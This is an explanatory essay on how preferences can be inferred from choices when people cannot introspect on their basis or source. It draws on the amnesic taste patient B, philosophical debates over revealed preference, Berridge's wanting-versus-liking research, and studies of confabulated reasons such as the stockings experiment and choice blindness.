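# Inferring preferences from behaviour when introspection cannot reach their source

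## A preference the chooser cannot account for

Inferring preferences from behaviour means working out what a person, animal or other agent favours from what it does when it has options. Parents do this with infants and shopkeepers with sales figures, while economists, psychologists and neurologists use more formal methods. The agent's own account usually helps, since most people can say which of two things they prefer and give some reason. But a person may react the same way to the same kind of option for years and still be unable to say what about it moves her or how she came to care about it. An observer then has only her reactions to go on, and she largely has to rely on them too.

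### Patient B

In 1975 a herpes simplex infection severely damaged both sides of the brain of a man researchers call B. It destroyed his amygdala, hippocampus and insula, a fold of cortex needed to recognise tastes, and damaged several other structures. The Caltech press release *Preferring a Taste and Recognizing It May Involve Separate Brain Areas* reports that thirty years later, at 72, he had a memory span of about 40 seconds. He could not recognise familiar people or name familiar foods by taste or smell, though his language and eyesight were largely normal. He showed remarkably little preference for anything in his everyday eating and drinking.

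In *Preferring one taste over another without recognizing either* (2005), Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues tested what remained of B's sense of taste. The trial counts come from *Choosing between the indistinguishable* (2005), a summary of the study on a psychiatry blog. B first tasted 38 drinks, each either sugar water or salt water, one at a time in random order. He called every one delicious and said it tasted like pop. Healthy volunteers, and other patients whose brain damage had spared the insula, stopped drinking the salt water after one sip.

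The researchers then put two beakers side by side, one sweet and one salty, and asked B to sip from each and drink the one he preferred. He chose the sugar water in 18 of 19 trials, and refused the salt water when they urged him to drink it. His behaviour before this test would have suggested that he could no longer taste the difference between the drinks and had no preference.

Luck is a poor explanation for B's choices. Nineteen random choices between two beakers have 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, equally likely outcomes, and only 20 of these include 18 or more sweet choices, so a man who picked at random would do as well as B about once in 26,000 such series. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is a safer assumption for B than for most people because he could not remember his earlier choices long enough to stick to them for the sake of consistency.

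B might still have gone by something other than taste. Smell is unlikely, since the healthy volunteers could not tell the drinks apart by smell and B could hardly smell at all. The researchers also thought it unlikely, at the concentrations they used, that he was going by how the drinks felt in his mouth. They dyed the drinks red and green without regard to the contents, according to Gizmodo's *After 30 Years, A Patient Was Able To “Taste” Again. Here’s How*, and B chose the sugar whichever colour it was. Gizmodo credits the dye with giving him back a primitive sense of taste, which is hard to believe, because nobody can find the sugar by a colour unrelated to it. At most, the dye helped B tell the two beakers apart. Caltech attributes the change in his behaviour to the comparison itself.

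### Existence, basis and source

B's case separates three questions that people treat as one in everyday talk: whether a preference exists, which feature of the options it responds to (its *basis*), and what produced it (its *source*).

The evidence that B had a preference is good. His choices were nearly uniform, they contradicted what he had said about each drink on its own, and he stuck to them under pressure.

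The researchers know more about the basis of B's preference than he ever did, because they mixed the drinks and knew that one contained sugar and the other salt. But their knowledge is only partial, because every time B chose the sweet drink he also avoided the salty one. His 19 choices therefore fit a liking for sweetness, a dislike of salt, or both. Offering him a choice between plain water and each solution in turn could distinguish these explanations.

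The experiment reveals much less about the source of B's preference. He may have been born with a liking for sugar, or he may have acquired it in the forty-odd years of eating and drinking before his illness. Adolphs says in the press release that taste preferences have both innate and cultural causes, which is surely right but does not settle where B's came from. B's injuries partly explain the brain mechanism. He chose reliably even though he lacked the taste cortex that recognition requires, so Adolphs and colleagues conclude that choosing among tastes does not require that cortex. A single patient with so much damage cannot show which of the surviving structures produced his choices.

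Basis and source are easy to confuse because people ask about both with the same question, "why?" Suppose a man cannot bear cloves. When asked why, he may say that he dislikes the smell, which is the basis, or that his childhood dentist's surgery reeked of clove oil, which is the source. If he has forgotten the dentist, he may well know the basis but not the source. An episode can affect someone who has no memory of it, as Tranel and Damasio found in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence* with a severely amnesic patient they call Boswell.

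B was probably conscious of having a preference. *Choosing between the indistinguishable* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the comparison gave him "an overt feeling that he would rather drink one solution than another". But he did not know what the two solutions were, and could not have said that the one he preferred held sugar.

*Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (Damasio, Damasio and Tranel, 2013) found every aspect of feeling intact in a patient whose insula had been destroyed on both sides by herpes encephalitis. Some neuroscientists had come to regard the insula as the only source of feelings in the brain, so the result removes one reason to doubt that a man without an insula could have felt such a preference. It is not direct evidence of what B felt with a beaker in each hand, and the researchers themselves say only that the feeling is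 likely.

Anyone who calls a preference "hidden" therefore needs to say what is hidden: its existence, its basis or its source. A preference is *hidden* if there is at least one of these that the agent cannot report. B could probably have reported that he preferred one of the beakers, but he could not report the basis or the source of that preference. A commuter, by contrast, may sincerely say that she sits anywhere on the bus and yet take a seat on the left every morning. She does not know she has this preference until a friend points it out, and even after accepting the point she may not know whether she sits there for the view or for the shade.

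### One drink or two

B showed a preference only when he had two drinks in front of him. Caltech concludes that he has no preference among drinks unless he can compare them within the 40 seconds his memory lasts. Adolphs says that a taste that gives the brain no information by itself can still acquire a relative value when the drinker compares it with another.

Part of this is unsurprising. A preference is comparative, and someone with a single drink can only drink it or leave it. A guest who likes both tea and coffee will accept whichever the host brings, and the host will not learn that she prefers tea until he offers her both. B's behaviour would be just as ordinary if he preferred sugar water to salt water and either drink to nothing.

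His refusal is harder to explain. He drank salt water with a pleased expression when it was offered alone, but refused it after the comparison. If the sugar water was still within reach, he may have refused because he wanted that instead. If it wasn't, the comparison had changed his response to the salt water itself, and no fixed ranking of sugar water, salt water and nothing can explain both results. The published accounts of the trials also leave open whether the comparison revealed a preference B already had or created one, since he would have made the same choice either way.

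In both cases the result depended on how the researchers asked. Offering drinks one at a time is a sensible way to find out what somebody likes, and it worked for every other participant, but B gave 38 identical answers.

### The terms

A *preference* here is a comparative attitude or disposition that favours one option over another, as when someone who enjoys both tea and coffee would rather have tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "A prefers X to Y", but notes that in everyday speech the word can also mean giving something priority or ranking choices. Another encyclopedia entry, *Preferences*, defines preferring one state of affairs to another as desiring it more strongly or favouring it. Philosophers disagree about what this attitude is, and some define it by the choices it would cause.

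The other terms are easiest to understand through one example. A woman has her coffee in the same café every morning and nearly always sits at the back.

A *reaction* is any observable response to options that can serve as evidence of a preference. Examples include her walk to the back table, her hesitation at the door when somebody else has taken it, and her poor rating of a café that has only window seats. Feelings also count if the agent notices them, such as slight relief on sitting down, even though nobody else can observe them directly. In B's case, the word "delicious" and the choice of a beaker were both reactions, but they supported different conclusions about B's preference.

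*Introspection* is learning about one's own mind in a way that is not available to other people. The woman learns of her relief this way. But suppose she recalls how often she has sat at the back over the past month and concludes that she must like it there. She has then learned about herself as an observer would, not by introspection, because the waiter could have drawn the same conclusion from the same mornings.

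A *stated preference* is what an agent says it prefers or would choose. If a friend asks the woman where she likes to sit, her stated preference is her answer, "by the window". A *revealed preference* is one that somebody attributes to an agent based on its actual choices. After thirty mornings, the waiter would conclude that she prefers the back.

When what she says conflicts with where she sits, neither is automatically the better guide to her preference. She may be mistaken about herself, or she may be giving the answer that sounds more sociable. She may also like the window but sit elsewhere because the door beside it lets in the cold, or because other customers have usually taken those tables by the time she arrives. The waiter has seen where she sat, but he may not have noticed which other tables were free. The word "revealed" is therefore optimistic, since choices are evidence for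 a preference and can mislead.

### What an inference has to deliver

"B chose the sugar water in 18 of 19 pairs" summarises past choices, so it will stay true whatever B does next. Saying that B *prefers* sugar water to salt water claims more, because it also covers pairs that nobody has offered him yet, such as tomorrow's, or the same drinks in cups instead of beakers. If he began to choose the salt water half the time under such trivial changes, that would be evidence against the preference.

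Predicting a new choice depends on knowing the basis of the preference. Someone who thinks that sweetness attracts B will expect him to choose sugar water over plain water, and probably artificially sweetened water too. Someone who thinks that salt repels him will expect no particular choice between sugar water and plain water, but will expect him to choose plain water over a salty broth. Both explanations fit the 19 trials equally well. In the café, the waiter who has noted only that his customer prefers the back table can't predict where she will sit when the owner moves the coffee grinder there. If she sat at the back for the quiet, she will move to the front, but if she liked having a wall behind her, she will stay and put up with the noise.

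The source of a preference also matters for prediction, mostly over longer periods. The man who dislikes cloves because of a dentist might lose the dislike after a few winters of drinking good mulled wine. If he had been born with it, we would have less reason to expect that change and more reason to look for the same dislike among his relatives.

A useful description of a preference also has to include the circumstances in which it holds. If Caltech's interpretation is correct, B's preference should disappear when two minutes pass between sips, because by then he will have forgotten the first taste. A carer told only that "B prefers sweet drinks", and not that this depends on comparing them, would expect him to refuse a glass of salt water at dinner, but his responses to drinks given one at a time suggest he would finish it and call it delicious.

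## What a preference is: a pattern in choices, a state of mind or a disposition

Saying that B prefers sugar water to salt water implies something about drinks he has never had. People who accept that claim can still disagree about whether it is true because of what he does and would do, or because of a state of mind that makes him do it. Philosophers of economics have argued over this for decades, because economists use preferences in nearly every model of choice and seldom say what they are. The answer affects what can be hidden, since people can observe a pattern in someone's choices but not a state of mind.

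### Preferences as patterns in choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without mentioning utility, which earlier economists had thought of as pleasure and could not measure. He started from choices and assumed only that a shopper who picks one batch of goods over a second does not also pick the second over the first. This gave him most of the standard results about demand, and Houthakker derived the rest in 1950 from a stronger assumption. Guala (2019) notes in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that historians disagree about whether Samuelson wanted to abolish preferences or only to tie them to evidence. Many economists took him to have shown that a preference is just a pattern in choices.

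Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a modern version of the view that a preference is a pattern in choices. To prefer one outcome to another is just to choose it, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are available. She is motivated by how widely decision theory applies, not by the old behaviourist distrust of minds. People choose on impulse, from habit, out of duty and after long thought, and the theory also fits the choices of rats and pigeons. Economists can use one theory for all these choices if they say nothing about the mechanism that produces them.

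Thoma's main example is her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, and her flatmate explains that she likes the taste of coffee better but wanted to keep her nerves down before an important meeting. To fit both mornings into one consistent ranking, he would have to rank more detailed options, such as coffee on a free morning and tea before a meeting, that include everything else that might sway her. Thoma doubts that she has an attitude to each of these combinations. She has simpler attitudes, to the taste of coffee and to staying calm, which explain what she drinks, while the detailed ranking only describes the resulting pattern in her choices.

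However, her actual choices are no more detailed than her attitudes. She drank coffee once and tea once, and the flatmate may still be surprised when she first has tea for a sore throat.

If Thoma is right, little about a preference can be hidden except its causes and the choices a person *would* make but hasn't made. Other passengers can see that a commuter always sits on the left of the bus before she notices it herself. Her preference also covers situations she hasn't faced, and an observer has to infer what she would choose in them.

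### Preferences as states of mind

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons. Nobody sees an electron. Physicists see a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber, and they believe in electrons because their best theory of such trails includes them. Dietrich and List argue for the reality of preferences in the same way, from three premises:

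1. The best theories of economic decisions contain something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, researchers provisionally treat what their best theories contain as real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Economists should therefore provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. Dietrich and List argue that economic theories can be about more than choices even if, as a behaviourist may object, choices are the only evidence economists have. Archaeologists similarly use pots as evidence of how people in ancient societies lived.

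The exception in the second premise is important because anyone who thinks that economic theory describes real choosers badly has a reason to doubt it, and so to resist the conclusion. The conclusion is also modest. If it is right, something in the agent has the function of a preference, which Dietrich and List take to be motivating action, but the conclusion leaves open what that something is like.

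Daniel Hausman, another mentalist and one of the philosophers Thoma argues against, holds that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, meaning that the agent ranks one option above another in light of everything she considers relevant. Thoma thinks such views require the agent to have conscious access to her evaluation. Dietrich and List do not require this. They hold that if something in the agent plays the role of a preference, that is enough to indicate a mental state, though there may be more to a mental state than playing that role.

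The two views disagree about the commuter, who sincerely says that she sits anywhere. If a preference is an evaluation she can consult, she has no preference between the sides, only a regular way of sitting. If a preference is whatever moves her to choose a seat, she has one without knowing it. On either view, a preference can be completely hidden from other people, as when a man would love to live by the sea but has never been able to afford it and has never told anyone.

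The basis of a preference can be hidden too. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. No ranking of the three apples produces both choices. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or comparing his apple with the one he leaves. His choices fit each of these explanations, and formal results show that such ambiguity is widespread. Dietrich and List think one explanation can still be correct, and that we may learn which by asking him or by watching him in other situations, such as at home, where he takes the largest apple.

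### Preferences as dispositions

Guala rejects both accounts. He thinks preferences are *dispositions*, like the solubility of salt. Salt dissolves when put in water, and a cook can know this without knowing any chemistry. Similarly, a person with a preference tends to make certain choices in certain circumstances, including her beliefs.

Different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. Guala imagines a man called Tony who was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, his stomach turned. The second time, he felt nothing, but he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. By the third time, avoiding pepperoni was a habit and he didn't think about it. We can rightly say each time that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza, although no single thought or feeling caused all three refusals.

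Guala's more striking example is a university committee that ranks three job candidates. One member ranks them Smith, Jones, Brown; another ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones; and the third ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith. The rules require the committee to compare two candidates at a time by majority vote. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, so the committee's preferences are circular. One person can produce the same circle if she compares three cars, two at a time, for comfort, speed and price and always picks the one that wins on two of the three criteria. Her circle is caused by a mental shortcut, whereas the committee's is caused by a voting rule, and none of its members has circular preferences.

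So there may be no single inner state to find. Someone who interviewed the committee members would not find one who prefers Brown to Smith, Smith to Jones and Jones to Brown. If Tony asks himself why pepperoni puts him off, he may get a different answer each time, or none, without being wrong about the preference.

Functionalists, who hold that something is a mental state if it plays the right role, can reply that they have always allowed such a state to have many mechanisms. Guala agrees that the dispute is partly about words, but he doubts that any one science of the mind will explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots. His slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". His disagreement with Dietrich and List about human beings is small, because he accepts that Tony's preference is psychological.

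### Why choices reveal nothing without beliefs

The best-known argument against the behavioural account runs as follows:

1. What people choose depends both on what they prefer and on what they believe about their options.
2. Two people with opposite preferences can therefore make the same choice, if their beliefs differ too.
3. If preferences were nothing but choices, two people who made the same choice would have the same preference.
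4. So preferences are not choices, and an observer can infer a preference from a choice only with the help of the chooser's beliefs.

Guala illustrates the second step with two restaurants. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight and goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes there because he prefers it. An observer can't tell their preferences apart by first inferring their beliefs from their behaviour. The observer would already have to know that Tony prefers Vesuvio to take his walking past it as a sign that he thinks it is closed.

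The third step is the weakest because it ignores the choices people would make in other circumstances. Tony would go to Vesuvio if he thought it was open and Vincent would not, so their patterns differ even though tonight's choices are the same. Guala calls it sensible to include these hypothetical choices, but points out that doing so brings back beliefs, the sort of psychological concept that behaviourists hoped to do without.

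*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that drawback and argues that it is small. Economists should describe the options as the chooser sees them. As Tony saw it, he was not choosing between two open restaurants, so what he did that evening is not evidence of how he ranks them. A feature belongs in the description of an option if the person would choose differently depending on whether they believed the option had it. Preferences are then choices between options described in this way, and the only mental states the economist needs are beliefs.

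Critics object that this still relies on preferences, because the obvious explanation of why some believed features count and others don't is that the chooser cares about them. The objection is fair, but weaker than they suppose. Thoma's flatmate can discover that meetings change what she drinks by comparing mornings with and without one, without a theory of what she cares about. A more practical drawback of her proposal is that someone watching from the street can't tell what Tony or Vincent chose, because they walked through the same door but, on her description, made different choices.

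Both sides now accept that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows, or correctly assumes, what the chooser believes. The researchers who tested B dealt with much of this problem by having him sip from both beakers before he chose. A waiter who sees a customer walk past the window tables can't be sure that she doesn't want one, because she may think they are reserved.

### Whether a preference can explain a choice

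The other main argument against equating preferences with choices is that economists cite preferences to explain choices, and usually mean that the preferences cause them. Nothing causes itself, so a preference can't be the choice it causes. If it were, "she ordered the falafel because she preferred it" would mean that she ordered it because she ordered it.

Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not name a cause. It can also work by unifying, which here means showing that a single choice belongs to a larger pattern. Thoma quotes a similar 1949 remark by the economist Little, that a map of England does explain the terrain, although the map-maker had only the terrain to work from. This is true up to a point, since a map shows a walker that the river bends east after the bridge, but not why it bends.

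Some behaviourists also want preferences to explain behaviour causally. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences* (2023) argues that behavioural preferences can do this when many different mechanisms would lead to the same behaviour, or when the behaviour is largely caused by the surroundings. Another defence relies on the idea that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Economists expect someone who chooses coffee over tea also to choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, and on this view the first choice may cause the second.

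An example shows why this fails. If a friend jogs her elbow so that her hand closes on the tea, nobody would then expect her to gamble for tea, because the friend has changed the movement of her hand but not whatever made her favour coffee. To change both choices, he would have to change something that causes both.

A behaviourist can instead say that circumstances cause choices, and that a preference is shorthand for which choice follows which circumstance. Another of Guala's examples raises a problem for this view. Neither Tony nor Vincent gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give, and is sorry that there won't be a fair. Vincent hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is a good reason to think he would give if he expected his neighbours to. A mentalist can explain this by saying that the regret and the willingness to give come from the same attitude.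 A behaviourist could learn from experience that people who express regret often give later, but she would have to accept the correlation without an explanation.

This is the most important objection for anyone who wants to infer preferences from reactions other than choices. The café customer's relief at sitting in the back is evidence of what she prefers only if it is connected to what makes her sit there. Dietrich and List allow for such evidence. So does Guala, because knowing the mechanism behind a disposition helps to predict it. Thoma's version of behaviourism survives the arguments against it, but only by including beliefs, as well as choices that nobody has made. With these additions, it differs from Guala's view mainly in that it explains less about what produces the choices.

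### Liking, wanting, habit and judgement

In everyday speech, "she prefers it" often suggests that she enjoys it more. People usually prefer what they *like*, in the sense of what gives them pleasure, but they can prefer one thing and like another more. Liking something and *wanting* it, or feeling drawn to it, can also occur without each other.

The evidence comes largely from the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. Yet when researchers ran a sugar solution into their mouths, their faces showed the normal signs of pleasure, such as licking the lips. A rat's face is an indirect measure of pleasure, but people with Parkinson's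 disease, who also lack dopamine, gave sugar and milkshakes normal ratings, even when they were apathetic.

Animals can also want something they have no apparent reason to like. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, stimulated the central amygdala, a region that helps to give things motivational importance, whenever rats encountered a metal rod that gave them painful shocks. The rats came to seek out the rod. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated this with more selective stimulation. In the two groups where it worked, rats took about 14 shocks a day over three days and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. Control rats took fewer than two a day, kicked bedding at the rod and then kept away. When the researchers switched off the laser that delivered the stimulation, the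 attracted rats' contacts with the rod fell to less than a quarter of their earlier level.

The rats might have put up with the shocks to get the laser stimulation. To check, Nguyen and Berridge let them earn the laser without the shocks. About 40 per cent didn't work for it, yet these rats had touched the rod nearly as often as the rest, roughly 14 times against 17. There were only 11 of them, so the stimulation may have been a small part of the rod's attraction, but it is unlikely to have been all of it.

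Pleasure still matters in ordinary choices. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* says that wanting normally works through the value of the reward, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. Someone who orders the same soup every week probably enjoys it, but her order doesn't prove that she does.

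*Habit* is different again. Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He always lit a cigarette after eating, and finishing the apple had prompted him to light one. Nothing in the story suggests that he had compared smoking with not smoking at that moment. Researchers often test for habit by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour continues, but Robinson and Berridge object that intense wanting could also sustain it. They add that people with addictions often have to improvise to get money and find a seller, which they could not do by following a fixed routine.

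A *value judgement* is a belief that one thing is better than another. A man may judge that a novel is better than the game on his phone, and better for him, but still play the game every night.

### Choosing what gives no pleasure

Suppose this man no longer enjoys the game. He knows the novel is on the bedside table, but he still plays until midnight.

A behaviourist would say that he prefers the game to the novel. His boredom doesn't count against this, because on this view preferring something doesn't require enjoying it. Dietrich and List would probably agree that he prefers the game, since something in him favours it and motivates him to play. The case is harder for a mentalist who thinks of preferences as total evaluations. If the evaluation is the man's considered verdict, he prefers the novel and acts against his preference every night. If it includes everything that sways him, he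 prefers the game, but he may not recognise the evaluation as his own.

On Guala's account, we find out by changing the costs. If the man would pick up the novel once the game cost him a pound a night, his playing responds to costs as preferences do, whether he plays from desire or habit. If no cost made any difference, his playing would fall outside the theory of choice. Guala says the same of a cocaine habit, though he adds that even addicts are rarely so insensitive to cost.

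The man at least knows which option he chooses, but Robinson and Berridge describe cocaine users who did not. In a study reported by Fischman, the users could press one button to inject cocaine or another to inject salt water. On one day the dose of cocaine was so low that it had no detectable effect on their heart or circulation and gave them no pleasure. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

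A behaviourist would say that these users preferred the weak cocaine and had lost count of their own choices. Dietrich and List could say that the users had a preference they didn't know about. If a preference has to be an evaluation the chooser can consult, the users had none, and something else caused their button presses. Guala would want to know what happened when the salt-water button also paid a few cents. None of them could settle the matter by asking the users again.

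## What introspection reaches and what it misses

The cocaine users in Fischman's study were mistaken about which button they pressed more. Most people are better at knowing what they chose. A woman knows which soup she ordered and can give a reason if a friend asks why. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people find such reasons much as an observer would, by thinking of a likely one.

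### Knowing the result but not the process

Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller. When someone is asked for her mother's maiden name, it comes to her at once, but if asked how she found it, she can only say that it just came. Yet she readily gives reasons for liking a man she met last week, such as his humour or his kindness. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where these reasons come from, if people can't observe themselves coming to like someone any more than they can observe themselves remembering a name.

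Their thesis has three parts:

1. People often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgement or a choice. Sometimes they are unaware of the stimulus, or even of their own response to it.
2. When they explain a response, they may not consult any memory of the process behind it. They may instead judge which causes are plausible, using theories that they largely share with other people in their culture.
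3. Their explanations are sometimes right, but only because the theory happens to fit the case. Direct awareness of the process has nothing to do with it.

Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked only that his worst enemies weren't at this one. His answer may well be true, but a friend who wasn't there could have given the same answer.

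The man can still know that he enjoyed the party. The thesis is mainly about causes, a word Nisbett and Wilson use for both what this report calls the basis of a preference and its source. One of their experiments concerns the source. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half of them saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and mostly found his accent attractive. The other half saw him being rigid and distrustful, and mostly found the same accent irritating. This second group said that the accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made the accent irritating. They knew that the accent irritated them but were wrong about the source of the irritation.

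### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence for the thesis was found by accident. Nisbett and Wilson were trying to influence people's opinions of clothes in a shop by changing how the clothes smelled. The smells had no effect, but the position of the clothes affected people's opinions of them.

In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When he asked whether position could have affected them, nearly all of them said no, and most seemed to find the question strange. The researchers found a similar preference for the right among 378 people who judged four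 different nightgowns.

People also credit influences that had no effect. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Students who read the description found the scene no more moving than those who didn't, but 86 per cent of them said the description had made it more moving.

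Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions were no better. Most of the things they had expected to influence people had no effect, and several they had thought irrelevant did influence them.

### The comparison with outsiders

A wrong explanation does not by itself show that someone lacks access to her own mind. She may have forgotten, or she may be embarrassed. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's explanations with those of outsiders, and argued in four steps:

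1. People often name the wrong cause for something they chose or felt.
2. Outsiders who have only read a description of the situation name the same causes.
3. Outsiders can't introspect on anyone else's mind, so they must be using general beliefs about what affects people.
4. The people themselves are therefore probably using the same beliefs.

The main support for this argument is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read the file of someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet the applicant. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then estimated how much each detail had affected each judgement. Outsiders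 who hadn't seen a file estimated how such details would affect their own judgements.

For intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The outsiders did just as well, at 0.98. For the other three judgements the readers' estimates were very poor, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better. The two groups agreed closely with each other on all four judgements, including the three they estimated badly.

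Nisbett and Wilson concluded from the result for intelligence that a correct explanation is not evidence of introspection if an outsider could have given it too. They proposed that a report should count as a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. This is a fair test, and people can pass it.

It is less certain that the readers failed it. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes.

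### An effect no single shopper could see

A more basic objection is that the participants lacked the information they needed to identify the effect. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, presents this as a mock recipe for proving that people lack insight: treat several groups differently, deceive them, and ask each person to identify what you varied. A woman who read that the applicant had spilled her coffee never saw the same file without that detail. Nisbett and Bellows calculated the effect by comparing the average ratings of two groups, and she was in only one of them.

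The shoppers all saw the same row of stockings but had a similar difficulty. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 would have picked the pair on the far right. The totals are evidence that position swayed some shoppers, but they don't show which ones. A woman who chose that pair and denied that its position had affected her may have been right, and the interviewer could not tell.

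Nisbett and Wilson could reply that this is their point, because a shopper who could observe her own mind at work wouldn't need to know what the other 51 people had picked. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks introspection reveals every influence on a choice, though few people believe that. The objection excuses the shoppers for not mentioning position, but it does less to excuse their confident denials that position mattered, because they could truthfully have said only that they didn't know.

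Smith and Miller also questioned whether position was a reason for the choice at all. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a 2014 critical review by Newell and Shanks, develops the idea. The shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. If each shopper compared every pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair when it seemed no worse, she would end up with the last of the four identical pairs. She would be choosing by quality as she judged it, and position would matter only because it decided which pair came last. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, a choice nobody would say was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

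This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. A shopper who followed the rule strictly would always choose the pair on the far right, but some chose the pair on the far left. Perhaps they imagined small differences between the pairs or used another rule. Nobody asked them whether they had compared the stockings in this way. An experimenter could test the idea by having people start from the right. If the idea is correct, they should then favour the left.

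If Newell and Shanks are correct, a shopper who praised the knit of her chosen pair was wrong about the stockings, because the others had the same knit. She may still have been right that she was going by quality, but she didn't know why one pair had seemed better than three others just like it.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) defends introspection more generally. It argues that people who use the stocking study to discredit introspection make two mistakes. They expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself, and they treat reasoning and looking back as if they were introspection. On this view, a shopper who works out afterwards why she must have liked a pair is not introspecting, so her mistake is not evidence against what she noticed while choosing.

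The second distinction is reasonable, because the interviewer did ask for reasons after the choice. But it defends introspection by narrowing what it covers. Someone who wants to know what a preference depends on will ask the person why she chose as she did, and needs to know how far to trust her answer, whether or not it comes from introspection.

The wider dispute remains open. Newell and Shanks find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the research they review. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, and that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people cannot report everything that influences them. An earlier debate also went unresolved. The psychologist Peter White had argued that people explain themselves more accurately when they remember the events of the process, but *A constructive replication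 of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no evidence of this in White's own data. White came to think that refining such tests further would probably be "an empty methodological exercise".

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be correct. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In three trials, he used a hidden card to hand over the face the participant had not chosen. The participant picked up the photograph and explained why they had chosen it.

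Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. The total was no more than 26 per cent when the researchers included swaps that people said in a later interview they had noticed. People noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they liked, but they noticed no more when the two women looked very different than when they looked similar. Johansson and his colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

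Some explanations fit only the face the person hadn't chosen, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked the dark hair. Others must have been about the face originally chosen, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling. Three raters found the explanations given after a swap just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest, without knowing which were which.

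Johansson, Hall and colleagues then looked for subtler differences. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006) reports a repeat of the experiment with 80 new participants, who detected 27.5 per cent of the swaps. This time the researchers counted the words in the explanations and used a computer to compare their meaning. They also encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers revealed which reasons were false. They still found very few differences.

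These experiments avoid the objection about groups because the experimenter knows which face each person pointed to, and so can identify a particular false explanation without comparing averages.

A man who chose the dark-haired woman's photograph and says he liked her hair may be right, even though another man gave the same reason after being handed her photograph in place of the one he chose. The similarity between their explanations shows only that a listener can't tell a true explanation from a sincere mistake. It doesn't show that people make up their ordinary reasons too, which Johansson and colleagues mention as a radical reading of their results.

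It is also unclear what goes wrong when people miss a swap. They may notice but not like to say so, though Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Or they may forget which of two strangers they pointed to a moment ago, and so describe what is attractive about the face in their hand. In that case, the experiment reveals little about whether they knew the basis of their choice when they made it. Vogel notes in a Lund thesis, *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, that researchers know very little about the mechanisms.

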